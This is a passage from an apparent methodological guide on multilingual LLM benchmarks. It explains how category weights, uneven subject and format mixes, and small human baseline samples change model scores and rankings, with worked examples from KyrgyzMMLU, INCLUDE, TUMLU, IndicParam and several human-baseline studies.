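standard error = √(*w*₁²*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n*₁ + … + *w*ₖ²*a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)/*n*ₖ)

Suppose a test has 400 science items and 25 law items, and a model scores 70% on both. The standard error of the item-weighted score is 2.2 points. With equal category weights it is 4.7 points, because 25 items now determine half the score. Dividing 1 by the sum of the *w*²/*n* terms gives the effective sample size, which here is about 94 items instead of 425. The effect is largest in tests with very small categories. LAG-MMLU has a single anatomy item, and equal weights for its 55 subjects would make that item worth 1.8 points.

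Builders can avoid most of this loss by choosing the weights first and then collecting items in roughly the same proportions. Equal numbers per category are better when the main purpose is to compare subjects.

### KyrgyzMMLU: the leader changes with the weights

KyrgyzMMLU has 7,977 items from Kyrgyzstan's national university entrance testing. They cover eight school subjects and medicine, with 1,550 items in biology and only 216 in medicine. Turatali and colleagues ran 14 open models on all the items. To save money, they ran another 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GigaChat-2-Max from the Russian company Sber, on 100 randomly chosen items per subject. The table shows the scores of those two without worked examples in the prompt.

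| Subject | Items in the full test | Share of the full test | GPT-5.1 | GigaChat-2-Max | GPT-5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,550 | 19.4% | 62 | 64 | −2 |
| Physics | 1,228 | 15.4% | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| Chemistry | 1,205 | 15.1% | 54 | 60 | −6 |
| Mathematics | 1,169 | 14.7% | 37 | 49 | −12 |
| Kyrgyz literature | 1,169 | 14.7% | 46 | 43 | +3 |
| Geography | 640 | 8.0% | 67 | 60 | +7 |
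| Kyrgyz history | 440 | 5.5% | 82 | 70 | +12 |
| Kyrgyz language | 360 | 4.5% | 77 | 55 | +22 |
| Medicine | 216 | 2.7% | 63 | 64 | −1 |
| **Equal weights** | | | **59.6** | **57.3** | **+2.2** |
| **Full test's item counts as weights** | | | **54.8** | **55.7** | **−0.9** |

Turatali and colleagues publish the equal-weight totals. The last row is this reference's own calculation, which multiplies each subject score by the subject's item count, adds the products and divides by 7,977:

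- GPT-5.1: (1,550 × 62 + 1,228 × 48 + … + 216 × 63) / 7,977 = 437,429 / 7,977 = 54.8
- GigaChat-2-Max: (1,550 × 64 + 1,228 × 51 + … + 216 × 64) / 7,977 = 444,500 / 7,977 = 55.7

The models' answers are the same in both rows. GPT-5.1's biggest lead is in Kyrgyz language, which makes up 11.1% of the score when all subjects count equally and 4.5% when all items count equally. GigaChat-2-Max's biggest lead is in mathematics, which goes from 11.1% of the score to 14.7%.

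Neither gap is statistically significant. Both models answered the same 900 items, so the comparison is paired, and its standard error comes from the formula above with *a*(1 − *a*) replaced by *d*, the share of items on which exactly one model is right. If *d* is 20% in every subject, the equal-weight gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points and would have to exceed 2.9 points to be significant. The item-weighted gap has a standard error of 1.7 points and would have to exceed 3.3 points, because its uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 900 items to about 717.

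The 2.2-point gap would be significant only if *d* were below about one item in eight, which is possible but unlikely. The subject scores alone imply that exactly one model was right on at least 68 of the 900 items, and two models from different companies that each miss about two items in five would normally disagree much more often.

There are other signs that the order isn't stable. Turatali and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers partly random, so a second run would give somewhat different scores. When the prompt included five worked examples, GPT-5.1 led under both weightings, 62.6 to 59.7 with equal weights and 57.9 to 56.1 with weights based on item counts.

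GPT-5.1's 22-point lead in Kyrgyz language, however, is too large to be luck, even after accounting for the chance of a large gap in any of the nine subjects. A developer choosing between these models learns more from that result than from either model's total score.

Recalculating all twelve models' scores in the same way leaves the top three in place (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large), but GPT-5.1 falls from joint fourth to seventh. Every model's score drops by 1.6 to 4.7 points, because the subjects with the most items are mostly harder for the models than history and geography, which have fewer items.

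### Choosing the weights after seeing the scores

If a builder wants a model that helps with science homework and weights the benchmark 30% mathematics, 30% physics, 20% chemistry and 20% biology, GigaChat-2-Max leads GPT-5.1 by 54.8 to 48.7. With equal weights on geography, history, language and literature, GPT-5.1 leads by 68.0 to 57.0. Each mix is reasonable for its purpose, but someone who tried several and published only one could make either model win. Builders therefore have to record the target mix before anyone runs the models.

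Even when categories have equal weights, the score depends on how the builder divides them. If Turatali and colleagues had treated Kyrgyz language and literature as one subject, as many schools do, there would have been eight categories, and GPT-5.1's lead with equal weights would have shrunk from 2.2 points to 0.9.

Some contests average ranks instead of scores. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025), a competition in speech recognition and language identification, ranks each system on each of six measures and then averages the ranks. Its organisers found that averages of the raw scores could order systems quite differently depending on how they grouped the measures, while averages of ranks put seven baseline models in the same order either way. However, ranks discard the size of each gap. With only two models, averaging ranks is the same as counting the subjects each one wins. GigaChat-2-Max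 beats GPT-5.1 by five subjects to four, because a one-point lead in medicine counts as much as a 22-point lead in Kyrgyz language.

Weights often matter much less than this. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for DNA models, ranked 40 models on 100 tasks, once weighting each task equally and once weighting each of 13 task categories equally. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Changing the weights reorders models only when their scores are close and their strengths differ. Similarly, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a small subset of a test is more likely to agree with the full benchmark when the two models being compared differ by a lot.

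### A language gap that comes from the mix

The mix of categories can distort scores more when people compare languages, because tests in different languages rarely cover the same subjects in the same proportions. For example, a model might score 80% on science and 50% on local law in each of two languages. If the test is 70% science and 30% law in one language, but 20% science and 80% law in the other, the model's overall score will be 71% in the first and 56% in the second.

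- 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%
- 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56%

The model seems 15 points worse in the second language, although it is equally accurate in both languages within each category. With two categories, the false gap is the difference in a category's share between the languages (50 points) times the difference in accuracy between the categories (30 points). Adding items wouldn't remove the gap, but using the same category weights for both languages would. With the two categories weighted equally, the model scores 65% in each language.

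Real comparisons need the same check. Qwen3-8B scores 75.9% on the English items that Turatali and colleagues chose for comparison and 32.1% on KyrgyzMMLU. The English items come from 17 MMLU subjects, such as college biology and US history, and none corresponds to Kyrgyz language or literature. Leaving those two subjects out of KyrgyzMMLU raises the score to only 32.9%, so they account for less than one point of the 44-point gap. The English questions may still be easier or harder than the Kyrgyz ones within each subject, and reweighting the subjects cannot correct for that.

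### INCLUDE: equal totals, different contents

INCLUDE is the broadest attempt to test many languages with their own exams. Romanou and colleagues collected 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. They looked for three types of exam:

- academic exams, from middle school to university, including national entrance exams;
- professional exams, such as those for doctors and lawyers;
- regional licences, such as those for driving or handling a boat.

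About 60% of the questions are newly collected. The rest come from existing tests, including ones in Arabic, Chinese, Persian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked the new questions against the documents they were extracted from, corrected mistakes and removed questions that referred to images or tables.

Romanou and colleagues gave regional labels to whole exams, and these labels mostly follow the subject, so a score for "regional" questions is largely a score for certain subjects. GPT-4o's scores were among the lowest on questions that need no regional knowledge, since these include mathematics and chemistry. History allows a fairer comparison, because some languages have exams on both national and general history. GPT-4o did better on general history in every such language except Telugu. In Armenian, it scored 41% on general history and 26% on national history, with 95 questions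 on each.

To compare models, Romanou and colleagues drew a smaller set of 22,635 items. It has at most 550 items per language, with up to 500 from regional subjects and up to 50 from science and mathematics. A lighter version has up to 250 items per language, all regional. Every item in both sets has four options.

This design gives every language the same chance level, and most languages the same number of items and share of science items. It doesn't control the topics of the 500 regional items. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in four languages.

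| Language | Items | Humanities and social science | Professional exams and licences | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | 500 humanities | 87.6% | none | 87.6% |
| Hebrew | 50 humanities, 500 licence | 62.0% | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Korean | 250 social science, 250 professional | 91.6% | 46.4% | 69.0% |
| Basque | 500 professional | none | 64.8% | 64.8% |

GPT-4o's published score is almost 19 points higher in Georgian than in Korean. On humanities and social science alone, it scores 4 points higher in Korean, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The whole apparent advantage of Georgian comes from the Korean professional exams, which have no Georgian counterpart. The Hebrew score is based mostly on licence questions. If its two categories had equal weight, it would fall from 86.2% to 75.3%, but 50 items would then determine half the score.

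Even within a category, the exams differ in difficulty from one language to another, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. In their comparison of old and new material, a model's score on existing tests was a good guide to its score on the newly collected questions within one language, but not a reliable one across languages. This suggests that a developer can use INCLUDE to choose a model for Korean with some confidence, but not to decide whether a model is better in Korean or in Georgian.

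Even with 22,635 items, choosing between close models still depends on how the categories are weighted. About 59% of the items are in humanities and social science, where Gemma-7B does better than Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-7B leads by 54.5% to 54.1% when every item counts equally, but Qwen2.5-7B leads by 55.2% to 54.8% when the five broad subject groups count equally. Both gaps are within sampling error, so the two models are best treated as tied.

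### TUMLU: equal counts, unequal difficulty

Isbarov and colleagues criticise INCLUDE for covering subjects and levels unevenly. Their test, TUMLU, has 38,139 middle- and high-school questions in eight Turkic languages. They tested models on TUMLU-mini, a more balanced subset with 100 questions per subject in each language where that many exist.

In Kazakh, all seven subjects have 100 items, but the maths questions cover only middle-school topics, while those in Turkish and Uzbek are modelled on university entrance exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% on maths in Kazakh, 77% in Turkish and 70% in Uzbek. Because the Kazakh questions are easier, these scores don't show that the model does maths best in Kazakh. The easy questions also raise the Kazakh average. Over all seven subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 83.0% in Kazakh and 84.9% in Turkish, a gap of 1.9 points. Without maths, the averages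 are 80.8% and 86.2%, and the gap widens to 5.3 points.

Other subjects also differ between languages under the same category name. "History" means national history in some languages and national plus world history in others. "Native language and literature" has only language questions in some languages. In Crimean Tatar, some of those questions have two or three options instead of four, so they are easier to guess.

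Some languages also have too few items to fill every category. Karakalpak has no history or maths items and only 28 each in chemistry and geography. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published Karakalpak score is 75.3%, the unweighted mean of its scores in five subjects. Weighting by number of items lowers this to 71.6%, because native language and literature has the most items and is by far the model's worst subject, at 42.2%.

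Builders can look for hidden differences in difficulty before running any model. Question length is an easy clue to check. The average TUMLU question has 63 characters in Azerbaijani and 205 in Turkish, which suggests that the Turkish questions require more than recalling a fact. School level is better evidence, so builders should record it for each item. They can then compare grade 8 maths in one language with grade 8 maths in another and leave out levels that exist in only one language.

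Isbarov and colleagues conclude that TUMLU is more useful for comparing models within a language than for comparing languages.

### IndicParam: the same exam in different formats

A test drawn from a single national exam can still be uneven. Maheshwari and colleagues built IndicParam from the 2012–2018 papers of the exam that Indian graduates take to qualify for university teaching posts and PhD places. It has 13,207 items in 11 languages, including Nepali, Bodo and Dogri, plus a separate set that mixes Sanskrit with English.

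About 73% of the items are ordinary multiple-choice questions. Most of the others involve matching two lists, putting events in order, judging whether a reason explains an assertion or finding an incorrect statement. Ordinary questions make up only 36.6% of the Bodo items, 33% of the Gujarati ones and 21.7% of the Dogri ones, so they must make up about 88% of the rest of the test.

The mix of formats could have a large effect on scores. If a model got 60% on ordinary questions and 40% on the other formats in every language, it would score about 58% on a test with 88% ordinary questions, but only 44% on the Dogri test. The published scores don't show such a clear pattern. GPT-5 did worse in Gujarati (40.0%) than in Nepali, Marathi or Odia, as expected from the format. Yet it scored 45.7% in Dogri, more than in Maithili, Konkani or Santali, where most questions are ordinary. Format may therefore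 lower some scores, but other differences between the languages' papers and in the models' knowledge also affect them. Comparing the languages on ordinary questions alone would remove the difference in format.

The mix of questions in IndicParam also varies by language. Maheshwari and colleagues classify each question as testing either knowledge or the language itself, such as its grammar. Language questions make up 27.8% of the Rajasthani items and 0.6% of the Gujarati ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 69.8% on language questions and 58% on knowledge questions. Applying these averages to both languages gives Rajasthani an advantage of about 3 points from the mix alone. The model actually scored 66.6% in Rajasthani and 51.7% in Gujarati, so the mix accounts for roughly a fifth of the 14.9-point gap.

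### When an uneven mix is right

An uneven mix of categories is appropriate when it matches the claim the score is used to support. INCLUDE was designed to test whether models understand the places where people speak each language, so it has ten regional items for every science item. Its item-weighted score within a language is suitable for that purpose, but not for measuring how well a model handles school subjects.

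If a benchmark is meant to show that a model could pass a certain exam, its categories should have the same weights as the exam, even if half the marks are for one subject. For an app that nurses will use, the best source for the weights is a log of the questions nurses ask. If no log exists, a builder can get a rough target mix with little effort by asking a dozen nurses to sort a hundred typical questions into categories. For a test of school knowledge, the weights can come from the curriculum's teaching hours.

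The published item counts are rarely a target mix in this sense. A builder can check whether this matters by calculating the total score with two or three defensible sets of weights. If the same model leads each time, the choice of weights is unimportant. If the leader changes, neither model is better overall, and the category scores should come first.

For comparisons between languages, the safest procedure has three steps:

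1. Keep only the categories that exist in every language, with the same school level and question format.
2. Give each category the same weight in every language.
3. Report how many items this left, because the answer may be too few to support any comparison.

Demographers do much the same when they compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population. They apply both countries' rates for each age group to a single standard population.

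Builders should also publish the accuracy and the number of items for every category, because a total score can't be reweighted without them. The recalculations of KyrgyzMMLU above are possible only because Turatali and colleagues published both.

### Categories with too few items

An important category can still have very few items. The table gives a rough guide to the conclusions a category can support, assuming a model with 70% accuracy and pairs of models that disagree on 20% of items.

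| Items in the category | 95% margin on one score | Smallest detectable difference | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points | 25 points | Merge it or leave it out |
| 50 | ±13 | 18 | Publish the score without a ranking |
| 100 | ±9 | 13 | Publish it, and compare only models that are far apart |
| 300 | ±5 | 7 | Compare models |

Merging categories is the easiest remedy, but the merged category has to mean something. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) left MMLU's "miscellaneous" subject out of its analysis because the questions were too varied to be one field. Physics and chemistry can reasonably become physical science. Merging Kyrgyz language and literature would be misleading, even though they seem closely related, because GPT-5.1 scored 77% on one and 46% on the other, and a combined score of about 62% would describe neither. Merging also changes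 the category weights, which is how it changed GPT-5.1's lead, so the builder has to settle the categories before seeing any results.

If a category can't be merged, a report can give its score with the item count and confidence interval but no ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 87% on Crimean Tatar geography in TUMLU-mini is 20 right answers out of 23, with a Wilson interval of 68% to 95%. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes giving each model a range of plausible ranks instead of a single place. It analyzes 15 models on MMLU and finds that their observed order on abstract algebra, which has only about 100 questions, can't be trusted. Some categories are too small even for this. In IndicParam, only 0.6% of the Gujarati items, about six questions, test the language itself.

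Collecting more items is the only remedy that adds information, and it helps most in the smallest categories. When categories are weighted equally, the full KyrgyzMMLU is about as precise as a test with 5,300 items spread evenly across them, because nearly a third of the variance comes from the 216 medicine items. Adding 100 biology items would raise the 5,300 figure by about 14, while adding 100 medicine items would raise it by more than 550.

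## Measuring how well people do on the same questions

GPT-5.1 scored 37% on the mathematics questions in KyrgyzMMLU. That score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak, the questions are hard or some of the answer keys are wrong. Giving people the same questions helps separate these explanations. A human baseline is the accuracy of a described group of people on the same items under described conditions. Many published baselines don't describe the group or the conditions, so readers can't tell what kind of people a model outperformed.

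### What a human score is for

Builders collect human scores for three purposes, which call for different people.

The most modest purpose of testing people is to check that speakers can answer the items. For this, the builder needs several answers to each item from fluent readers who didn't write it, and then examines the items that most of them missed. The average score hardly matters for this purpose.

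A human score can also set a ceiling, the highest accuracy that a well-informed test-taker could reach. Only the best-qualified people, given time and reference works, can show where that ceiling lies. How often two specialists agree is a useful clue. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had people and models decide whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant a group, any person of some kind or one particular person. Hartmann and a colleague first labelled the comments separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which means they agreed on roughly 89% of the comments, given that the three labels were about equally common. The best model matched the key on 94.5%, more often than the two experts agreed with each other. At that level, a difference of a point or two between models may reflect judgement calls in the key more than skill.

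The most ambitious reason to measure human performance is to claim that a model does better than people. For this, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. They should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the model. The result is the percentage of people the model outscores, which is more informative than a comparison with the average.

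| Purpose | Who should answer | Rough number of people | What to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that items are answerable | Fluent readers who didn't write them | 3 to 6 per item | Items that most people missed |
| Fix a ceiling | Specialists with time and reference works | 2 to 5 per subject | Their scores and how often they agree |
| Support "better than people" | A sample of the group that the claim names | 30 or more, each taking part of the test | The average, the spread and the interval |

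### ID-MoCQA: three graduates and 7,795 questions

*No Shortcuts to Culture* (Permadi, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-MoCQA, a test of Indonesian culture built from an older set of questions about customs in 11 provinces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the questions so that the test-taker has to work out the province from a clue. One question asks which cloth Mrs Gabe buys for her daughter-in-law in the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies. The dance identifies the province as North Sumatra, where the right cloth is *ulos*. Every question has three options, so random guessing would score about 33%.

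Three university graduates, all native speakers of Indonesian, answered all 7,795 questions without outside help. At 30 seconds a question, that would take each of them about 65 hours. They scored 66.6%, 68.1% and 75.3%, an average of 70.0%. On the same questions in Indonesian, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.0% and GPT-5 scored 81.4%, which Permadi and colleagues report as more than ten points above the human baseline.

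The 70.0% could be off because of the questions or because of the people. For the questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 7,795), or 0.5 points, and a 95% margin of about 1 point. The real margin is probably nearer 2 points, because the questions are reworded versions of at most 1,847 originals.

The uncertainty from the choice of people is far larger:

1. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.65 points.
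2. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 2.7 points for their average.
3. With so few people, the standard deviation is itself a rough guess. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one. For three people, which gives two degrees of freedom, it is 4.30.
4. The margin is 4.30 × 2.7, or 11.6 points, so the interval runs from 58% to 82%.

GPT-5's score falls just inside that interval and Claude's just outside it. Both models clearly beat these three graduates, but their lead over Indonesian graduates in general could be more than twenty points or almost nothing. The interval also assumes that the three were a random sample of graduates, whereas benchmark builders usually recruit whoever they can reach.

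More questions would not narrow the interval much. Suppose *P* people each answer *n* questions drawn at random, their average accuracy is *a*, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of *b*. The standard error of the average is then about

√((*b*² + *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) / *P*)

Testing more people shrinks both terms inside the brackets, while a longer test shrinks only the second, which in ID-MoCQA is already about one-eightieth of the first. The table gives the 95% margin for different designs, assuming that people differ as much as the three graduates did.

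| People | 100 questions each | 1,000 questions each | 7,795 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±16.2 points | ±12.0 | ±11.6 |
| 5 | ±8.1 | ±6.0 | ±5.8 |
| 10 | ±4.7 | ±3.5 | ±3.3 |
| 30 | ±2.4 | ±1.8 | ±1.7 |

Thirty people answering 100 questions each would give 3,000 answers, about an eighth as many as the three graduates gave, and the margin would be about a fifth as wide. The table is only a planning aid, because three people are too few to show how much graduates differ. The true spread could easily be half as large or several times larger.

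The single average also hides large differences between provinces. On questions about Bali, West Java and Central Java, which most Indonesians know fairly well, the graduates scored 84% and the leading models 86%. On provinces far from the economic and political centres, such as Papua and Aceh, the graduates scored 65% and the models 77%. The graduates named the right province 95.1% of the time, so the machine-written clues were not the main obstacle. Permadi and colleagues infer that training data cover the regions more evenly than one person's experience does. This is plausible, but the three graduates can come from only a few of the 11 provinces. A group of Papuans would be a better comparison for questions about Papuan customs, and they might well score above 77%.

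### Finding people to take the test

National exams can supply the largest samples of human answers. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used four official exams for *KoGEM*, a test of 1,524 Korean grammar questions. For the university entrance exam and a national achievement test, a private education company publishes how many people got each question right, based on more than 10,000 responses per question. The high-school equivalency and civil service exams had no such figures, so a research firm recruited a separate paid group for each and collected at least ten responses per question.

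These two kinds of evidence differ in precision. If half of all people get a question right, the standard error for that question is half a percentage point with 10,000 responses and 16 percentage points with ten. The overall human score of 63.0% combines results from exam candidates and paid panellists. OpenAI's o1-preview, at 81.0%, was the only one of the 27 models to beat it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.0%, which is too close to the human score to tell which is better, since different panellists could have moved the human average by a few points.

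Paid panels let a builder recruit the specific group a benchmark needs. For *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) used the crowdworking site Prolific to recruit 480 people, 40 native speakers for each of 12 languages. Participants read one or two simple sentences about who did what to whom and answered a yes/no question, 126 times in all. The researchers replaced 39 people who didn't finish, failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast or slowly.

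People scored between 94% and 98% in every language. These similar scores are also a check on the translations, because speakers of a language with a garbled translation would have scored lower. In Japanese, people scored 98% and the three models between 51% and 59%, so poor translation can't explain the models' results.

None of the 12 languages is very small, and Catalan is probably the smallest. Even English panels quickly run out of eligible participants. Hartmann wanted female native speakers aged 20 to 27 with skills in English language, but too few people on Prolific met those criteria to require a linguistics degree as well.

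Collecting answers by e-mail worked for Slovene, which has only about two million speakers. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) describes SloPragEval, a set of 300 questions about what a speaker really means. In one, Ema returns from a holiday in a forest cabin and says only that it was very green, which implies that she didn't enjoy it. Volunteers who applied through social media each received 50 random questions by e-mail, which kept the test off the open web. Of the 79 people who got a questionnaire, 57 returned a complete one, which gave every question at least six answers.

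The volunteers averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Chance would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points when each person answers only 50 questions, so the standard deviation of their true abilities was probably only about 3 points. The average has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. GPT-5 scored 81% to 83% on the 240 questions in the test set, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The number of questions limits the comparison, and Brglez and Vintar reasonably treat GPT-5 and the volunteers as performing equally well.

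Benchmark builders who have no other participants can nearly always test people they know. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) describes a test in which three clues point to a single Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink made with eggs and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Nine unpaid native speakers from the researchers' personal network took part, without a time limit or web access. Two answered all 200 questions and scored 49.5% and 61.0%. The other seven split the questions and together scored 51.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 59.2%, above the human average of 54.0% but below the better of the two people who answered every question. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 beats Dutch speakers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, well above everyone who took part.

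As a last resort, authors can check their own work. More than 350 researchers wrote questions about everyday life for *Global PIQA* (2025) in return for co-authorship. Its main set has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. At least one native speaker checked each question, and native speakers checked 97.8% of the questions more than once. In a late round of review, authors still changed 7.3% of the questions in the original language.

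This method reaches languages that no panel covers, but approving a question is different from answering it without seeing the key. The guidelines asked for questions that an average native speaker would probably get right, and only testing average native speakers can show whether the questions meet that standard. Such testing matters most where models do badly. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model scored 65%, when guessing would give 50%. If a few Ekpeye speakers outside the project scored 95%, the low score would clearly be due to the model and not to flawed questions.

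| Source of people | Example | Answers per question | Can a small language use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam statistics | KoGEM, two of its four exams | Over 10,000 | Only if schools or the state hold exams in the language and someone publishes results by question |
| Paid panel | The 12-language comprehension test | 40 people | Rarely, because few speakers register |
| E-mailed volunteers | SloPragEval | At least 6 | Often, if many speakers read the language and use the internet |
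| Personal network | The Dutch word puzzles | 3 | Yes |
| Authors' own checks | Global PIQA | 1 or more checkers | Yes, but they give no independent score |

Education ministries may have unpublished exam statistics. A benchmark builder who asks a ministry for its questions, as Turatali and colleagues did, can also ask for the percentage of candidates who got each one right.

### Who is missing from the sample

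All these methods favour people with schooling, internet access and a link to a university. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. It cites a review of human baselines that found small samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and scores with no measure of uncertainty.

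How leaving people out affects the score depends on the test. Excluding people without secondary schooling, as Burnell and colleagues propose, makes sense for a test of school chemistry. For questions about planting seasons or funeral customs, it may remove the people who know most. Recruiting through a city university may do the same, because it will mostly miss rural speakers.

A test may also mark speakers of other dialects wrong for their normal usage. KoGEM has a category on official norms, including standard spelling and pronunciation, and people scored 54.3% on it, their lowest result in any category. A low score here may reflect how someone was taught to write more than how well they know Korean.

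Fluent speakers who seldom read their own language are the hardest group to test with a written test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked their evaluators to rate their own language skills from 1 to 5.

| Average self-rating | Fongbe (7 people) | Hausa (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 4.71 | 4.67 |
| Speaking | 4.57 | 4.50 |
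| Reading | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Writing | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The two groups are equally comfortable in conversation, but the Fongbe speakers are much less used to the written language. Adjovi and colleagues attribute this to schooling, since schools in Nigeria and Niger teach Hausa spelling, while few people learn to read Fongbe formally. Written Fongbe also marks tone with accents, which distinguish words that otherwise look alike. The evaluators were recruited through academic networks, so Fongbe speakers in general probably find the written language even harder to read.

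These people rated translations and didn't take a test. A written test would measure their reading as well as their knowledge, so a model could outscore them without knowing more about Benin. The obvious remedy is to read the questions aloud. One group working on *Global PIQA* did something similar when they read their questions to their parents and grandparents to check that the wording and customs rang true. A builder who does this should publish listeners' and readers' scores separately, because having to remember four spoken options also makes the task harder.

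Romero and colleagues suggest using a language model to correct for missing groups. They give the model a question, a description of a known group and the share of that group that got the question right, and the model estimates the share for the whole world population. In checks on subgroups of real test-takers, their best versions of the method made small errors. The method works least well for small languages, where it is most needed, because it relies on the model's knowledge of the speakers, who have left little text.

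### Students, crowdworkers and the meaning of "they"

Whether a model beats people can depend on which people are tested. In Hartmann's study, 73 people each labelled 48 of the Reddit comments, which took about an hour. Seven were local students with good marks in linguistics, and the other 66 were crowdworkers, 41 of whom had listed English language among their skills.

| Human baseline | Accuracy |
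|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who listed English-language skills | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 69.0% |
| The better half of the annotators, after screening | 78.5% |
| Local students | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and the crowdworkers with listed skills | 86.2% |
| Best single person | 95.7% |

A model that scored 75% would do better than both groups of crowdworkers but worse than the students. The choice of comparison group therefore matters for weaker models, which include many of the models that developers can run themselves. It made no difference for the strongest model, Kimi K3, which scored 94.5% and did better than every group.

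It's unclear why the students did better. They were mostly second-language speakers of English, while the crowdworkers were native speakers, so growing up with the language doesn't explain the gap. The students had linguistics training, and two had taken a course on gender in English. They also earned more (30 Swiss francs against £15 an hour) and worked in a spreadsheet instead of a web form. With only seven students, the 12-point gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.104).

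The other rows show how much the human score depends on how it is calculated. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. If three people are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. Averaging only the better half of the annotators raises the score because they are selected using the same scores that are then averaged. The top individual score among 73 people partly reflects luck, and on 48 comments a score of 95.7% has an interval of roughly 86% to 99%. A paper could report any of these figures as "human performance", but the safest is the average of a group described in advance.

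### Time, tools, pay and subject knowledge

The same people will score differently under different conditions. The clearest measurement comes from tests in which people and models answer questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 people online on 960 such questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two options. It varied how long the picture stayed on screen and whether people saw the question first. The table gives their accuracy.

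| Time to look at the picture | Question shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people who had just a glimpse of the picture, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. On one benchmark, the gap between conditions reached 24 points.

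Kang and colleagues also looked at the reports that introduced 101 picture-question benchmarks. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people were tested. Only one mentioned a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, but readers can't check. For V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%. In HumanVQA, people reached at most 60.6% on a sample of the V\* questions, probably because they couldn't zoom in.

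Written questions don't vanish after 80 milliseconds, so the effects on a text benchmark may be smaller. Several conditions still need attention:

- **Tools.** The annotators who made the keys for UrduMMLU could search the web. Their answers are good evidence of what a careful person can find out, but comparing them with a model that has no search tool would be unfair to the model.
- **Blank answers.** In one full run of the Dutch puzzles, a person got 78 of the 200 questions wrong and had left 47 of those blank. On a four-option test, 47 blanks would throw away about 12 lucky guesses, which is six points on a test of 200. Models almost always answer, so people should have to answer too.
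- **Time and fatigue.** Hartmann split the comments into blocks of 48 to keep people from tiring. Someone who works through thousands of questions in a row will make mistakes that have nothing to do with knowledge.
- **Pay.** The Dutch and Slovene testers were volunteers, and the panels paid. None of these projects varied pay by itself, so its effect on scores is unknown.
- **Subject knowledge.** Suppose specialists score 85% in their own subject and 50% in the other nine on a ten-subject test. Each of them scores 53.5% overall, but a human baseline that takes every subject from its own specialist is 85%. A model that scores 70% in every subject beats each specialist overall and loses to each one in that specialist's field. Both figures are honest if the report says which one it is using.

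### Why a small baseline is still worth having

These standards might leave most small languages with no human baseline, since a builder may find only three speakers. A smaller baseline is reasonable if the aim is to check the items. Kang and colleagues accept that the published scores they couldn't reproduce were meant only to show that people could do the tasks. Three graduates are enough to show this for ID-MoCQA, because even the lower end of the interval for their score, 58%, is far above the 33% expected from guessing.

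People's wrong answers can also reveal faults in a test's instructions or keys. Hartmann's instructions said that words like "everyone" were plural, but many annotators treated them as referring to any person. Hartmann decided the annotators had a point and revised the categories for later work.

A question that nobody gets right may be hard rather than faulty. None of the people solved 43 of the 200 Dutch puzzles, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 31 of those, so most were hard. On multiple-choice items, the wrong answers people choose help distinguish hard questions from faulty ones. If four people guess on a four-option item, all four will miss the key about a third of the time, but they will all choose the same wrong option only about once in 85 items. When four people agree on an answer that isn't the key, the key is probably wrong or the item rests on a common misconception.

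### A minimum design

The following plan needs twelve speakers for under two hours each, or about 20 hours in total.

1. Decide which group the score will describe, for example "adults in two districts who speak Fongbe daily", and write it down before recruiting.
2. Find twelve people who had no part in making the test. Look for a range of ages, places and levels of schooling, and avoid taking more than three from one university, office or family. Ask each of them where they grew up, what schooling they had and how often they read the language.
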